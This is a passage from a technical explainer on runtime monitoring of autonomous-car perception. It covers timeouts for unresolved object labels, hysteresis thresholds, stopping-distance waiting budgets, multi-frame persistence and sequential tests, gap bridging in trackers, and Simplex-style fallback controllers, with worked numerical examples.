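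An engineer can state the same timeout by looking backwards: raise an alarm if the object has been in view for one second and had no class at any point in that second. This condition is either true or false at every frame, and the monitor needs only a record of the past to check it. The alarm comes at the same moment in both versions, since both have to wait for the second to pass, but with this version the monitor always has a current answer to give the planner. For this reason, *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) uses only past-looking rules. STPL also has symbols for the past, but its software focuses on future-looking rules and works backwards from the last frame, so it can run only after the drive.

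### A timeout, frame by frame

Engineers can program a timeout as a state machine, which is always in one of a few states and changes state when a specified condition holds. Suppose the monitor gives every tracked object one of three states:

- **Unresolved:** A new object starts in this state, with its timer at zero. The timer runs.
- **Resolved:** The object has had the same label for three frames in a row. The timer stops.
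- **Alarm:** The object has been unresolved for 0.6 seconds. The car begins its fallback action.

An object in the alarm state becomes resolved once its label has stayed the same for three frames. The 0.6-second time limit is only an example, and the next section explains how to choose one.

The table shows this timeout applied to the object in the running example, which is 60 m ahead when the detector first reports it. The last two columns show faulty timers. One restarts whenever the label changes, and the other restarts because the tracker gives the object a new identity at 0.4 seconds.

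| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Label | Correct timer (s) | Restarts with each label (s) | Restarts with a new identity (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 60 | pedestrian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 58 | cyclist | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 56 | cyclist | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 54 | pedestrian | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 52 | pedestrian | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | cyclist | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
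| 0.6 | 48 | pedestrian | 0.6, alarm | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 46 | cyclist | alarm | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 44 | cyclist | alarm | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 42 | cyclist | resolved | 0.2, resolved | 0.5, resolved |

The correct timer raises an alarm when the object is 48 m away. The label then holds for three frames, and the object becomes resolved at 42 m. Neither faulty timer raises an alarm.

### Timers that never fire

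The timer that restarts with each label never exceeds 0.2 seconds, and the same design never fired on the Tempe record. A temporal-logic formula avoids this fault because later events cannot change the time stored in *x*. The rule applies again in every frame, with a new *x*, but the first deadline still applies.

The logic gives no such protection against a change of identity, because it finds an object in later frames by its identity number. In the fourth KITTI frame, object 2 is a cyclist and object 3 is a pedestrian beside it. In the fifth, the number 2 belongs to a pedestrian whose box is almost exactly where object 3 was. The number has probably moved to a different person, but the record shows a cyclist turning into a pedestrian. Identity errors can therefore cause false alarms about changing labels, as well as restart timers.

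Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that the tracker gives each object a unique, lasting identity, but they also describe an alternative, in which the rule treats two detections as the same object if their boxes overlap and their classes match. That won't work for a rule about changing classes, because an object whose class has changed no longer counts as the same object, so nothing can violate the rule. Matching by overlap alone avoids this but can mix up people who are close together, such as the cyclist and pedestrian in the KITTI frames. For a timeout, it's safer to let a new track inherit the timer of any track that has just vanished from the same place, because a mix-up then usually causes a needless alarm rather than a missed one.

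Even a correct timer can't detect a label that is consistently wrong. If a cyclist is labelled "vehicle" in all ten frames, the monitor marks the object as resolved after 0.2 seconds, whatever the time limit.

### Scores that hover near the threshold

The state machine above ignores scores. Suppose it instead counts a label as resolved whenever its score is at least 0.70, and the scores in six successive frames are 0.66, 0.72, 0.69, 0.74, 0.68 and 0.71. The object switches between unresolved and resolved with each frame, although its score barely changes. If the timer resets to zero each time the object counts as resolved, the timeout never fires.

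Hysteresis prevents this by using separate thresholds for entering and leaving a state. A thermostat does the same when it turns the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C, so the boiler doesn't keep switching on and off around 20°C. The monitor could mark a label as resolved only when its score reaches 0.80, and as unresolved again only when the score drops below 0.60. A new object with the six scores above then stays unresolved, and its timer keeps running. If its score had reached 0.85 just before, the same six scores would leave it resolved.

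The drawback is that the monitor still accepts a label whose score has dropped to 0.61. If the scores are calibrated, about two in five such labels are wrong. An engineer who sets the trust threshold by weighing unflagged errors against needless alarms should therefore use the result as the lower threshold and place the upper one above it. If an unflagged error is as bad as nine needless alarms, the lower threshold is 0.90, so the monitor might start accepting a label at 0.95 and stop when its score falls below 0.90.

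The same idea can stabilize the label. The classifier could keep its current label until another class leads by at least 0.10. In the running example's second frame, cyclist leads pedestrian by only 0.07 (0.41 to 0.34), so the label would stay "pedestrian". A stable label helps path prediction, but the object is as ambiguous as before. A monitor that received only the stabilized labels would count three identical labels in a row and mark the object as resolved, so it should use the classifier's original output.

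Some published rules contain similar pairs of thresholds. An STPL rule requires that a pedestrian whose confidence score is above 0.8 keep a score above 0.7 for the next second, which allows for small dips. PerceMon's rule about consistent scores uses the same two values but looks back to the previous frame. As worded, this rule can't detect that an object has permanently disappeared, because it applies only to objects in the current frame. It detects a gap only if the object returns with a high score. To detect the disappearance itself, the monitor would have to check that each object in the previous frame is still there.

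### Software for checking the rules

Engineers used temporal logic to monitor control systems before they applied it to perception. Signal Temporal Logic (STL), for example, describes how quantities such as speed and distance change over time. But it needs a fixed list of quantities, and the number of objects in a camera frame keeps changing. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, solved this by adding statements about the class and score of every object in a frame. According to Hekmatnejad and colleagues, TQTL can express the rule that an object must keep its class, but not rules about how objects overlap or hide one another.

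PerceMon checks rules written in an extension of TQTL that includes the position and size of boxes. Besides the rule about consistent scores, Balakrishnan and colleagues gave it a rule that each object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by more than 30%. They tested both rules in the CARLA driving simulator, in scenes designed to be hard for the detector. In one scene, a cyclist crosses a poorly lit road after sunset. In another, a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly steps out.

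The researchers measured only how long the checks took. With two objects in view, each rule took about 7 microseconds per frame. With ten, the score rule took 0.54 milliseconds and the overlap rule took 0.63 milliseconds. At 10 frames per second, that is less than 1% of the time between frames. Doubling the number of objects from five to ten made the checks 27 to 39 times slower. A rule that compares pairs of objects has only four times as many pairs to check, so the extra pairs do not explain the whole increase. The results do not show how many detector errors the two rules caught, so they do not establish that PerceMon is useful.

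STPL can express a wider range of rules, but some of them take much longer to check. If a rule refers to three objects and a frame contains five, the software may have to try 5³ = 125 combinations. In the worst case, the time also grows with the square of the recording's length, so a recording twice as long can take four times as long to check. That is tolerable for stored data, where STPL has produced its most concrete result.

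One rule about occlusion says that if an object with a high confidence score suddenly disappears away from the edge of the image, another object must be hiding it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied this rule to the reference labels of KITTI's 21 tracking recordings and found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of them. In one recording of 390 images, the software took less than two seconds to find three inconsistent frames. In each, a car's label had changed from partly to largely occluded since the previous frame. The rule can reveal that labels disagree, but somebody still has to look at the images to decide which one is wrong. The check is worth doing because engineers use these labels to train and test detectors.

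*Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (Anderson, Fainekos and colleagues, 2024) instead uses regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text, to describe sequences of frames, such as a car in at least three consecutive frames. The tool works on recordings and live data, and found more than 20,000 matches in 296 milliseconds. The example pattern accepts any car in each frame, so three different cars that each appeared for one frame would match it. To check a persistence rule, a monitor would also have to confirm that the track is the same across frames.

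### Testing a timed rule on a pedestrian detector

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents FAME, a framework that turns written requirements into monitoring code. An engineer fills in one of two templates, and FAME converts it to signal temporal logic (STL) and generates a small program.

The first template requires a response within a set time. In one example, whenever an object is a pedestrian less than 30 m away, its score must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. At 10 frames per second, that deadline covers the current frame and the next, so the rule would not catch a score that flickered between 0.9 and 0.3 on alternate frames. The second template avoids this problem by requiring the score to exceed a threshold in a minimum share of the frames in a time window.

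Yang and Wang tested a rule of the second kind, which required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead to have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They ran a YOLOv4 detector in 200 CARLA scenarios, half of them ordinary and half made difficult with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios. In the difficult ones, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In one failure, a mailbox hid part of a pedestrian and the score dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, glare made a pedestrian disappear from the detector's output for 12 frames.

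The rate of 29 out of 31 mainly shows that the generated code works as intended, because Yang and Wang identified failures by checking whether the detector's output broke the safety rule, and the monitor checks the same rule. The rate does not measure how many of the failures would have led to a collision, or how many dangerous errors the rule would miss.

In the two misses, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the rule about pedestrians never applied. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian a statue. Checking this rule requires ground truth, which a car on the road doesn't have, so the car would need other evidence, such as whether the "statue" is moving.

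The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector and less than 1 MB of memory. Its memory use grows with the length of the time window, because it has to store every frame that the rule covers.

### Cars whose software has no labels

These rules all need objects with labels, scores or boxes, which some end-to-end networks do not produce. Two papers from May 2026 propose monitors that could still apply timed rules to those networks.

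*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* replaces labels with distances between embeddings. The engineer collects reference images of a situation, and a pretrained network converts each one into an embedding. While the robot operates, the same network converts the current camera image, and the monitor measures the distance from that embedding to the nearest reference embedding. If the distance is below a threshold, the monitor treats the situation as present. Temporal operators such as "always" work as before.

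In the paper's example, a robot arm must not be holding an object, and the reference images show an empty gripper. The threshold for distance from these images is 0.409. Four successive frames have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so their margins below the threshold are 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. Because the rule must hold in every frame, its overall score is the smallest margin. The negative margin in the fourth frame therefore breaks the rule, just as the gripper takes hold of the object. The shrinking margin could also serve as an early warning.

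The method depends heavily on the choice of reference images and on whether the network places similar situations close together. The researchers tested it on robot navigation and object handling, but not on driving. Driving would be harder because a handful of pictures can't represent all the ways a person might appear in front of a car. They set the thresholds by conformal prediction, so the guarantee holds only if the calibration examples and new data are exchangeable.

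Hoxha and colleagues instead train a network to estimate from images how comfortably a safety rule is satisfied. If the rule requires a certain clearance ahead, the estimate is positive when there is room to spare and negative when the car is too close. They compare two versions:

- The rolling monitor estimates seven quantities in each frame, such as the clearance in different directions. It stores the estimates and calculates from them whether each rule has held over time.
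- The semantic monitor directly estimates the result over time, for instance the smallest clearance in the last 17 frames. It has to learn 70 such quantities, which is harder, but its errors don't build up over a long window.

Both methods subtract a safety margin from their estimates and certify a rule as satisfied only if the result is at least zero. Conformal calibration sets the margin so that the adjusted estimate has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the true value. In the weaker version of the guarantee, the 90% applies to a randomly chosen moment in each episode. The stronger version guarantees that in at least 90% of episodes, no adjusted estimate is ever too high.

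The tests ran both monitors on 567 recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, each lasting 8.8 seconds. One rule required enough clearance ahead throughout the last 17 frames, and in these recordings the car always met it. With the weaker guarantee, the semantic monitor certified this 85.5% of the time and the rolling monitor 74.4%. With the stronger guarantee, the figures fell to 40.7% and 65.5%. The rest of the time, the monitors could not confirm that the car had enough clearance, even though it did. A car that slowed down whenever this happened would do so very often.

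This guarantee also assumes that episodes are exchangeable, and calibration requires a record of the true distances, which test data can provide. The Waymo test left out the hardest part of perception, which is detecting road users from sensor data. Its input was a series of top-down pictures, 64 by 64 pixels, that the researchers drew from the dataset's record of each road user's position, so a pedestrian whom a camera would have missed in the dark still appeared in the picture.

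## How long can the car afford to wait for a clearer answer?

The timeout in the running example allowed 0.6 seconds for the object's label to settle. Whether the car can safely wait that long depends on its speed, its brakes and how far away it first detects the object.

### The waiting budget

The waiting budget is how long the car can keep driving at constant speed after first detecting a stationary obstacle and still stop in time. Suppose the car travels at speed *v*, first detects the obstacle at distance *d* and brakes at a constant rate *a*. Braking takes *v*²/2*a* metres. The car can use the remaining distance to wait, and dividing it by the speed gives a time. The system delay *δ*, during which the software acts on its decision and the brakes respond, comes off that time:

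*W* = (*d* − *v*²/2*a*)/*v* − *δ*

In the running example, the car travels at 20 m/s and first detects the object at 60 m. Braking hard at 7 m/s² takes 28.6 m, which leaves 31.4 m, or 1.6 seconds at that speed. Subtracting a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car can wait about 1.3 seconds for a clearer answer.

Braking at a comfortable 3 m/s² takes 66.7 m, and only 60 m is available, so gentle braking won't stop the car in time even if it starts at once. If the software decides to brake in the first frame, the car travels 6 m during the delay and must then brake at 3.7 m/s² to stop within the remaining 54 m.

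The table gives the budget in seconds for other speeds and detection distances, assuming the same delay. The first figure in each cell is for hard braking and the second is for gentle braking.

| Speed | Detected at 30 m | Detected at 60 m | Detected at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 2.0 / 1.0 | 5.0 / 4.0 | 9.0 / 8.0 |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 0.6 / none | 2.6 / 1.2 | 5.3 / 3.9 |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | none / none | 1.3 / none | 3.3 / 1.4 |
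| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | none / none | none / none | 0.9 / none |

Doubling the speed from 10 to 20 m/s cuts the time the car can wait before responding to an object at 60 m by about three-quarters. The figures overstate this time because they assume that the brakes reach full force instantly. With the jerk limit that Uber used before the Tempe crash, the car would need 42 m to stop from 20 m/s, and the time it could wait would fall from 1.3 to 0.6 seconds.

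A timeout has to fire before the budget runs out. The 0.6-second limit fires when the object is 48 m away, which leaves the car enough room to stop by braking at 4.8 m/s². The same limit would be needlessly short at 10 m/s, and too long if the car were travelling at 20 m/s and first detected the object at 30 m. A deadline based on distance adapts to both cases. The monitor fires when the remaining distance falls to *v*²/2*a* + *vδ* plus a safety margin. For hard braking from 20 m/s, that distance is 34.6 m plus the margin.

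That sets the latest moment at which the timeout can safely trigger. To avoid needless alarms, engineers also need to know how long the system usually takes to settle on a label for a harmless object. If it often takes longer than the time available, no timeout will work at that speed, and the car has to drive more slowly or detect objects earlier.

*Safe Trajectory Synthesis for Autonomous Driving in Unforeseen Environments* (Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues, 2017) proves a stricter condition for stationary obstacles. A car that replans at regular intervals can always keep a safe path if it senses obstacles at least two planning periods plus its stopping time ahead. With 0.3 seconds per plan and hard braking from 20 m/s, that comes to about 3.5 seconds, or 69 m at full speed, so a detection at 60 m does not meet the condition. The condition is stricter mainly because it multiplies the whole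 stopping time by the car's top speed, although a braking car covers only half that distance. The proof does not cover obstacle detection. If the car spends half a second confirming each obstacle, it must sense obstacles 10 m farther away.

### When the obstacle moves

An obstacle that moves towards the car uses up part of the distance while the car waits, reacts and brakes. If it can approach at up to *u*, the budget becomes

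*W* = (*d* − *v*²/2*a* − *uv*/*a*)/(*v* + *u*) − *δ*

In the running example, the budget falls from 1.3 to 1.0 seconds for a pedestrian walking towards the car at 1.5 m/s, and to 0.4 seconds for a cyclist approaching at 5 m/s. It rises to about 5 seconds for a vehicle driving away from the car at a steady 10 m/s, but only as long as that vehicle doesn't brake.

An obstacle can also enter the lane from the side. The time the car can wait then depends on how far away the obstacle is when it becomes a threat, no matter how long the car has been tracking it. If someone steps off the kerb 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the car has no time to wait.

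The formula ensures only that the car has stopped before the obstacle reaches it. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) calls this passive safety and proves it for robots that know an upper limit on how fast obstacles move. A passively safe robot may still stop somewhere that makes a collision unavoidable. The paper's stronger version also leaves other road users enough room to stop, which gives the car even less time to wait.

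### What several frames buy

A persistence rule spends part of the budget on collecting more frames. Suppose the detector misses a real obstacle in 10% of frames and reports a false one at a given spot in 1% of frames. If the errors in different frames are independent, a rule that requires three detections in five frames misses the obstacle only when the detector misses it at least three times. The probability is

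10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

or about 0.9%. The same calculation for false alarms gives about 0.001%. The table compares this rule with some others.

| Detections required | Real obstacle missed | False obstacle accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 3 | 27% | 0.0001% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 4.9% |

The 3-of-5 rule reduces both kinds of error, but it takes up to half a second at 10 frames per second, during which the car travels 10 m. It usually takes less, confirming 73% of real obstacles by the third frame and 95% by the fourth. Requiring three detections out of three shortens the longest wait but misses more than a quarter of real obstacles, because a single missed frame is enough to fail the test.

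Engineers can also base the window length on the time available. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) uses a 10-of-15 rule to judge whether errors caused by faulty hardware persist. The window has 15 frames because the study allows about 0.5 seconds to react and the data has 30 frames per second. With the error rates above, and if errors are independent between frames, this rule would accept a false obstacle with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. That is an implausibly low rate of one false alarm at a given spot in tens of millions of years of driving.

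### When errors repeat

The weak assumption is that misses are independent from one frame to the next. Successive frames show the same object in the same light, from almost the same position, so a detector that misses it once will probably miss it again. In the extreme case, the detector misses the same 10% of obstacles in every frame, and the combined miss rate stays at 10% however many frames the rule uses.

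Most errors lie between these extremes. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) describes misses with a two-state Markov chain, in which an object is either detected or missed and the chance of switching depends only on its current state. Two settings control the share of time the object goes undetected and the average length of a gap. The researchers tested the driving software Apollo in a simulator with gaps averaging up to 10 seconds. They argue that long gaps, which standard detection scores don't capture, can matter more than the average error.

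The same model shows how quickly the benefit of the 3-of-5 rule disappears as the average run of errors gets longer. The miss rate stays at 10% per frame and the false-alarm rate at 1%.

| Average run of errors | Real obstacle missed | False obstacle accepted |
|---|---|---|
| independent frames | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 2 frames | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| 5 frames | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| errors never end | 10% | 1% |

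If errors last half a second on average, the rule removes only about a tenth of them. Waiting longer would remove more, but the time available limits how long the car can wait.

The safety argument in *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) depends on this assumption. The paper analyses a car that is braking comfortably from 40 km/h for a stopped vehicle when its lidar detector loses that vehicle. If the car then speeds up, the worst distance for this is 19.65 m from the vehicle, where 0.48 seconds without braking (five frames at 10 frames per second) is enough to cause a crash. The tracker keeps a lost object for nine missed frames before dropping it, so a crash takes at least 14 misses.

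In KITTI recordings, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames from uncrowded scenes. Salay and colleagues raised this rate to 6.7% to allow for sampling error, and used 11% for crowded scenes. They assumed that misses were independent from frame to frame and calculated that at least 14 misses would occur in about 0.01% of approaches to a stopped vehicle.

They acknowledge that the assumption fails for unusual vehicles, which the detector will probably keep missing once it has missed them. If the detector never recognised one vehicle in a thousand, those vehicles alone would put the rate at 0.1%, ten times the calculated figure.

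### How long detector errors last

*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a KITTI driving recording in which a lidar detector misses a distant car for three frames and then detects it again. The misses probably occur because the car is far away and black surfaces absorb laser light. A tracker that treats the misses as independent, each with a 5% chance, lowers its estimated probability that the car exists from 99.9% to 11%, while one that models misses as persistent lowers it only to 87.5%.

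They tested such a tracker on ten KITTI recordings containing 281 vehicles and scored it with MOTA, which subtracts points from 100 for missed objects, false detections and mixed-up identities.

| Tracker | Strong lidar detector | Simple lidar detector |
|---|---|---|
| Expects both kinds of error to persist | 86.6 | 74.7 |
| Does not expect misses to persist | 86.4 | 73.4 |
| Does not expect false detections to persist | 81.4 | 60.6 |

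Allowing for persistent false detections made a large difference, which suggests that false detections often stay in the same place from frame to frame. The difference was small for persistent misses, but this doesn't show that misses are independent between frames, because the tracker already accounted separately for objects hidden behind others, a common cause of long gaps.

Other measurements concern an object's position rather than whether the detector finds it. The review *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes models that reproduce long-term correlations in position errors, fitted to recordings from KITTI and European highways. In one test in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021), plausibility checks caught over 95% of brief position errors larger than 0.4 m, but they caught a smaller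 share as the errors became more frequent and continued across several frames.

None of these results gives a typical gap length for the table above, so the engineer has to measure it by running the car's own detector on labelled recordings and counting the frames in each unbroken series of errors. The engineer should count separately for night, rain and other conditions, because an average over all of them would hide the longest gaps.

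The car's own movement also helps. As the car gets closer, a distant object appears larger in the image and reflects more laser pulses, and poles that happened to resemble a vehicle no longer do from the new angle. Two frames half a second apart therefore give the car more information than two successive frames.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

The 3-of-5 rule always requires three detections, even if the first two are very convincing. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, instead stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. As set out in *Fast sequential forensic camera identification* (2015), the test multiplies together one ratio per observation:

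Λ = Πⱼ *P*(*x*ⱼ | obstacle) / *P*(*x*ⱼ | no obstacle)

Here *x*ⱼ is the detector's output in frame *j*. The test accepts the obstacle as real when Λ reaches an upper threshold *A*, rejects it when Λ falls to a lower threshold *B*, and otherwise takes another frame. If *α* is the acceptable false-alarm rate and *β* the acceptable miss rate, suitable thresholds are roughly *A* = (1 − *β*)/*α* and *B* = *β*/(1 − *α*).

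With the error rates used above, a detection multiplies Λ by 0.9/0.01 = 90, and a frame without one multiplies it by 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1. If the engineer accepts a miss rate of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, then *A* = 4,900 and *B* = 0.02. Two detections in a row bring Λ to 8,100, and the test accepts the obstacle. Two frames in a row without a detection bring it to 0.01, and the test rejects the obstacle. One of each brings Λ to about 9, so the test continues.

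If the frames are independent, this test misses 1.0% of real obstacles and accepts about 0.01% of false ones. The 2-of-3 rule makes nearly three times as many errors of each kind. For a real obstacle, the test takes 2.4 frames on average, and the 2-of-3 rule takes 2.2 if it stops as soon as the result is certain. The test makes fewer errors because it uses extra frames only on unclear cases.

*Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues, 2020) explains that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average for given error limits only if the observations are independent and identically distributed and the probabilities in the ratio are exactly right. A detector on the road meets neither condition. If misses last five frames on average, the chance of missing a real obstacle in both of the first two frames is 8%,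 rather than the 1% expected if frames were independent. The test would then reject at least 8% of real obstacles, four times its limit.

Repeated false detections can make a tracker too confident that an object exists. Motro and Ghosh describe a detector that reported a nonexistent vehicle beside the road in several successive frames, apparently because a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles stood close together. The detector gave it a confidence score of only about 0.15. In a simplified calculation, a tracker that treats four such detections as independent becomes 99.8% certain that there is a vehicle.

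Ebihara and colleagues developed a version that allows for correlations with a set number of earlier frames. A neural network learns from video how much each new frame adds to the evidence. This version was more accurate than other classifiers while using fewer frames, but the test videos showed handwritten digits, human actions and faces rather than traffic. The network would also make the monitor harder to verify. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) found that detectors that combine frames detect objects sooner, on average, than single-frame detectors with the same false-alarm rate.

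Wald's test also has no deadline, so an ambiguous object could keep it running longer than the car can safely wait. *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms* (2020) describes a related problem in which the penalty for waiting grows over time and the system must decide by a final moment. A car can combine the test with a deadline, but the engineer then has to choose what happens if the test has not reached a decision by that time.

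### Bridging short gaps

A detector can briefly miss an object that is still visible, for example because of motion blur or a change in lighting. *ALBIREO* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) calls this "detector flicker". Unlike label flicker, it removes the object from the detector's output. Trackers deal with brief misses by predicting where the object should be and keeping it in their output.

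The ALBIREO system saves energy by running the detector on only some video frames. When the detector runs but fails to find an established object, ALBIREO can output a predicted box instead, but only if the object's last real detection scored at least 0.5, and for at most two detector runs in a row. After that, it drops the object.

In a test on 200 dashcam clips from BDD100K with the YOLO26x detector, ALBIREO bridged a gap for at least one object in 61% of the frames where the detector ran. Adding the bridging rule raised average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false detections, from 0.577 to 0.617. Bridging two frames would do little for an object that stays undetected for seconds, so many of the gaps must have been short.

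In early trials, limits of five or eight frames made the results worse because old boxes stayed in the output after they stopped matching any object. These clips have five frames per second, so two frames last 0.4 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 m/s covers 8 m. Five frames last one second, during which it covers 20 m. Taherin and colleagues advise treating the limit as a short length of time rather than a fixed number of frames.

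A box that persists too long can make the car brake for an object that has gone. It can also be in the wrong place: if a pedestrian suddenly turns at a crossing, the predicted box continues in the old direction, and the planner may steer towards the person. Bridging gaps between detections can also prolong false ones. *High-temporal-resolution event-based vehicle detection and tracking* (2022) describes a method that recovers missed vehicles between frames with an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness. The same method could turn an occasional false detection into a continuous one.

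Remembering an object for longer after the detector loses it can still be safer in some situations. The tracker that Salay and colleagues studied keeps lost objects for 0.9 seconds, so the car continues braking for a stopped vehicle that the detector has briefly missed. Without this memory, it could take only five misses at the wrong moment to cause a crash, rather than 14. Engineers could therefore have the tracker remember an obstacle in the car's lane for longer than one beside the road, though this would cause some needless braking.

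Bridging can also make a persistence rule count too many detections. When Taherin and colleagues scored their results, they gave each predicted box the confidence of the object's last real detection. If a monitor received boxes like these, one real detection and two predictions would look like three detections. The tracker should mark predicted boxes so that the monitor doesn't count them as new evidence.

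Bridging works only once the detector has found the object. *CaTDet* (2018) argues that the first detection matters most in driving because it determines how soon the car can respond, and that later gaps are easier to repair. In the running example, a first detection one second late would come at 40 m and leave a budget of less than 0.3 seconds. *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (2019) counts a detection only if it arrives within a set window. However, its delay model assumes the same chance of detection in every frame, so it underestimates how long a persistent miss can last.

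### Two defaults for when time runs out

If the evidence is still unclear when time runs out, the car must either drive on or brake. Its default can be to brake only once the system has confirmed an obstacle, or to brake unless the system has ruled one out.

Under the first default, the car drives on while the object remains unconfirmed. If the object is real, the car can no longer stop in time. Uber's action suppression in Tempe similarly held back braking while the software checked the hazard. Under the second default, the car brakes for every unresolved object, including shadows, steam and detector errors, and unnecessary hard braking has its own dangers.

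*Failing to Learn* (2017) points out that test drivers easily spot false detections, because the car often stops or swerves for nothing. A missed object may leave no sign unless the car nearly hits it. The study also reports that misses far outnumbered false detections in the best detectors of the time. A team that relies on test drivers' complaints may therefore tune its car towards the first default without realising how many real obstacles the rule leaves unconfirmed.

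Even the second default doesn't cover objects the detector never reports. For those, the car needs positive evidence that the lane is clear, such as the lidar points in certified control.

The car can use the threshold rule to choose between the defaults for each object. If failing to brake for a real obstacle is as bad as 99 needless stops, the car should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle is at least 1%. Suppose that one in 100 objects of this kind is real, and that the detector has reported this one in one of two frames. Wald's ratio of about 9 raises the probability from 1% to about 8%, so the car should brake even though the test is undecided. This calculation has the same weakness as the test, since repeated errors make the probability look more certain than it is.

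The car can also begin to slow down before it has to decide whether to brake hard. In the running example, if it starts braking at 3 m/s² after the usual 0.3-second delay, it can wait until 2.8 seconds after the first detection to decide, compared with 1.3 seconds at constant speed. If the system rules the object out after half a second, the car has slowed by only about 1.5 m/s.

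## What should the car do when a rule fires?

A monitor improves safety only if the car's response is safer than carrying on. If the car brakes hard for an unresolved object 60 m ahead, the vehicle behind may hit it. The car can also cause harm by moving again after it stops. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi stopped after hitting a woman, then pulled over with her underneath it. Engineers therefore have to design the response as carefully as the rule that triggers it.

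### Two controllers and a switch

Many fallback designs follow the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers trust. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues describe its three parts in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) and build a version for a delivery robot. The high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives and needs no safety proof. The high-assurance controller may perform worse, but engineers can prove that it keeps the vehicle safe when it takes over within a known range of situations. A decision module checks each action the high-performance controller proposes and switches to the high-assurance controller if the action could be unsafe.

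The car has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still keep it safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls such situations recoverable. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a stationary object 20 m ahead has not hit anything yet, but its situation is not recoverable because it can no longer stop in time.

In the running example, suppose the trusted controller brakes hard and needs 34.6 m to stop, including the system delay. The decision module checks the distance once per frame, and the car covers 2 m between checks. When the object is 38 m away, the module can wait, because the object will still be 36 m away at the next check. At 36 m it has to switch to the trusted controller, because by the next check the object would be 34 m away and the car could not stop in time.

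This calculation assumes the distance to the object is known. In a car, that distance comes from perception, so a switch that relies on the main detector will fail whenever the detector misses the object. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) therefore gave the safety layer its own lidar-based obstacle detector. They also argue that the layer doesn't need labels, because to avoid a collision the car has to stay out of all the space that obstacles occupy, regardless of which obstacle is where.

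That is a good reason to brake for an object without waiting to classify it. But the argument assumes that the car knows where every obstacle will be at each moment, and predicting where a moving obstacle will be often depends on knowing its class. Bansal and colleagues accept that class labels help with prediction and with planning manoeuvres.

### Six responses to the object at 60 m

The mildest response is to treat the object as the most vulnerable class it could plausibly be. If the scores are 0.40 for pedestrian and 0.35 for cyclist, neither class is the worse case in every respect, because the two move differently, so the planner should avoid the paths that either could take. The car doesn't have to slow down unless one of those paths crosses its own. This response needs a bounding box and a list of plausible classes from perception, and it fails if the detector has deleted the object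 or if the true class is not on the list.

The car can also stop accelerating, which requires only weak evidence that something is ahead. This helps very little at a steady 20 m/s, since the car still reaches the object in about 3 seconds. It helps more when the car is pulling away from a junction, because a slower car needs less distance to stop.

Braking gently, at 3 m/s², gives the monitor up to 2.8 seconds to gather evidence. This requires a fairly accurate distance to the object and a lasting track, which the monitor uses to check whether new evidence concerns the same object. Gentle braking alone can't stop the car in time, so this stage needs its own deadline.

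Before braking hard, the car needs good evidence that something is in its path or about to enter it, and an accurate position for that object. The object's class matters less. Hard braking mainly endangers whoever is behind. Suppose a driver is following at the same 20 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at up to 7 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 7 m/s², the driver needs a gap of 30 m to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 3 m/s², a gap of about 6 m is enough.

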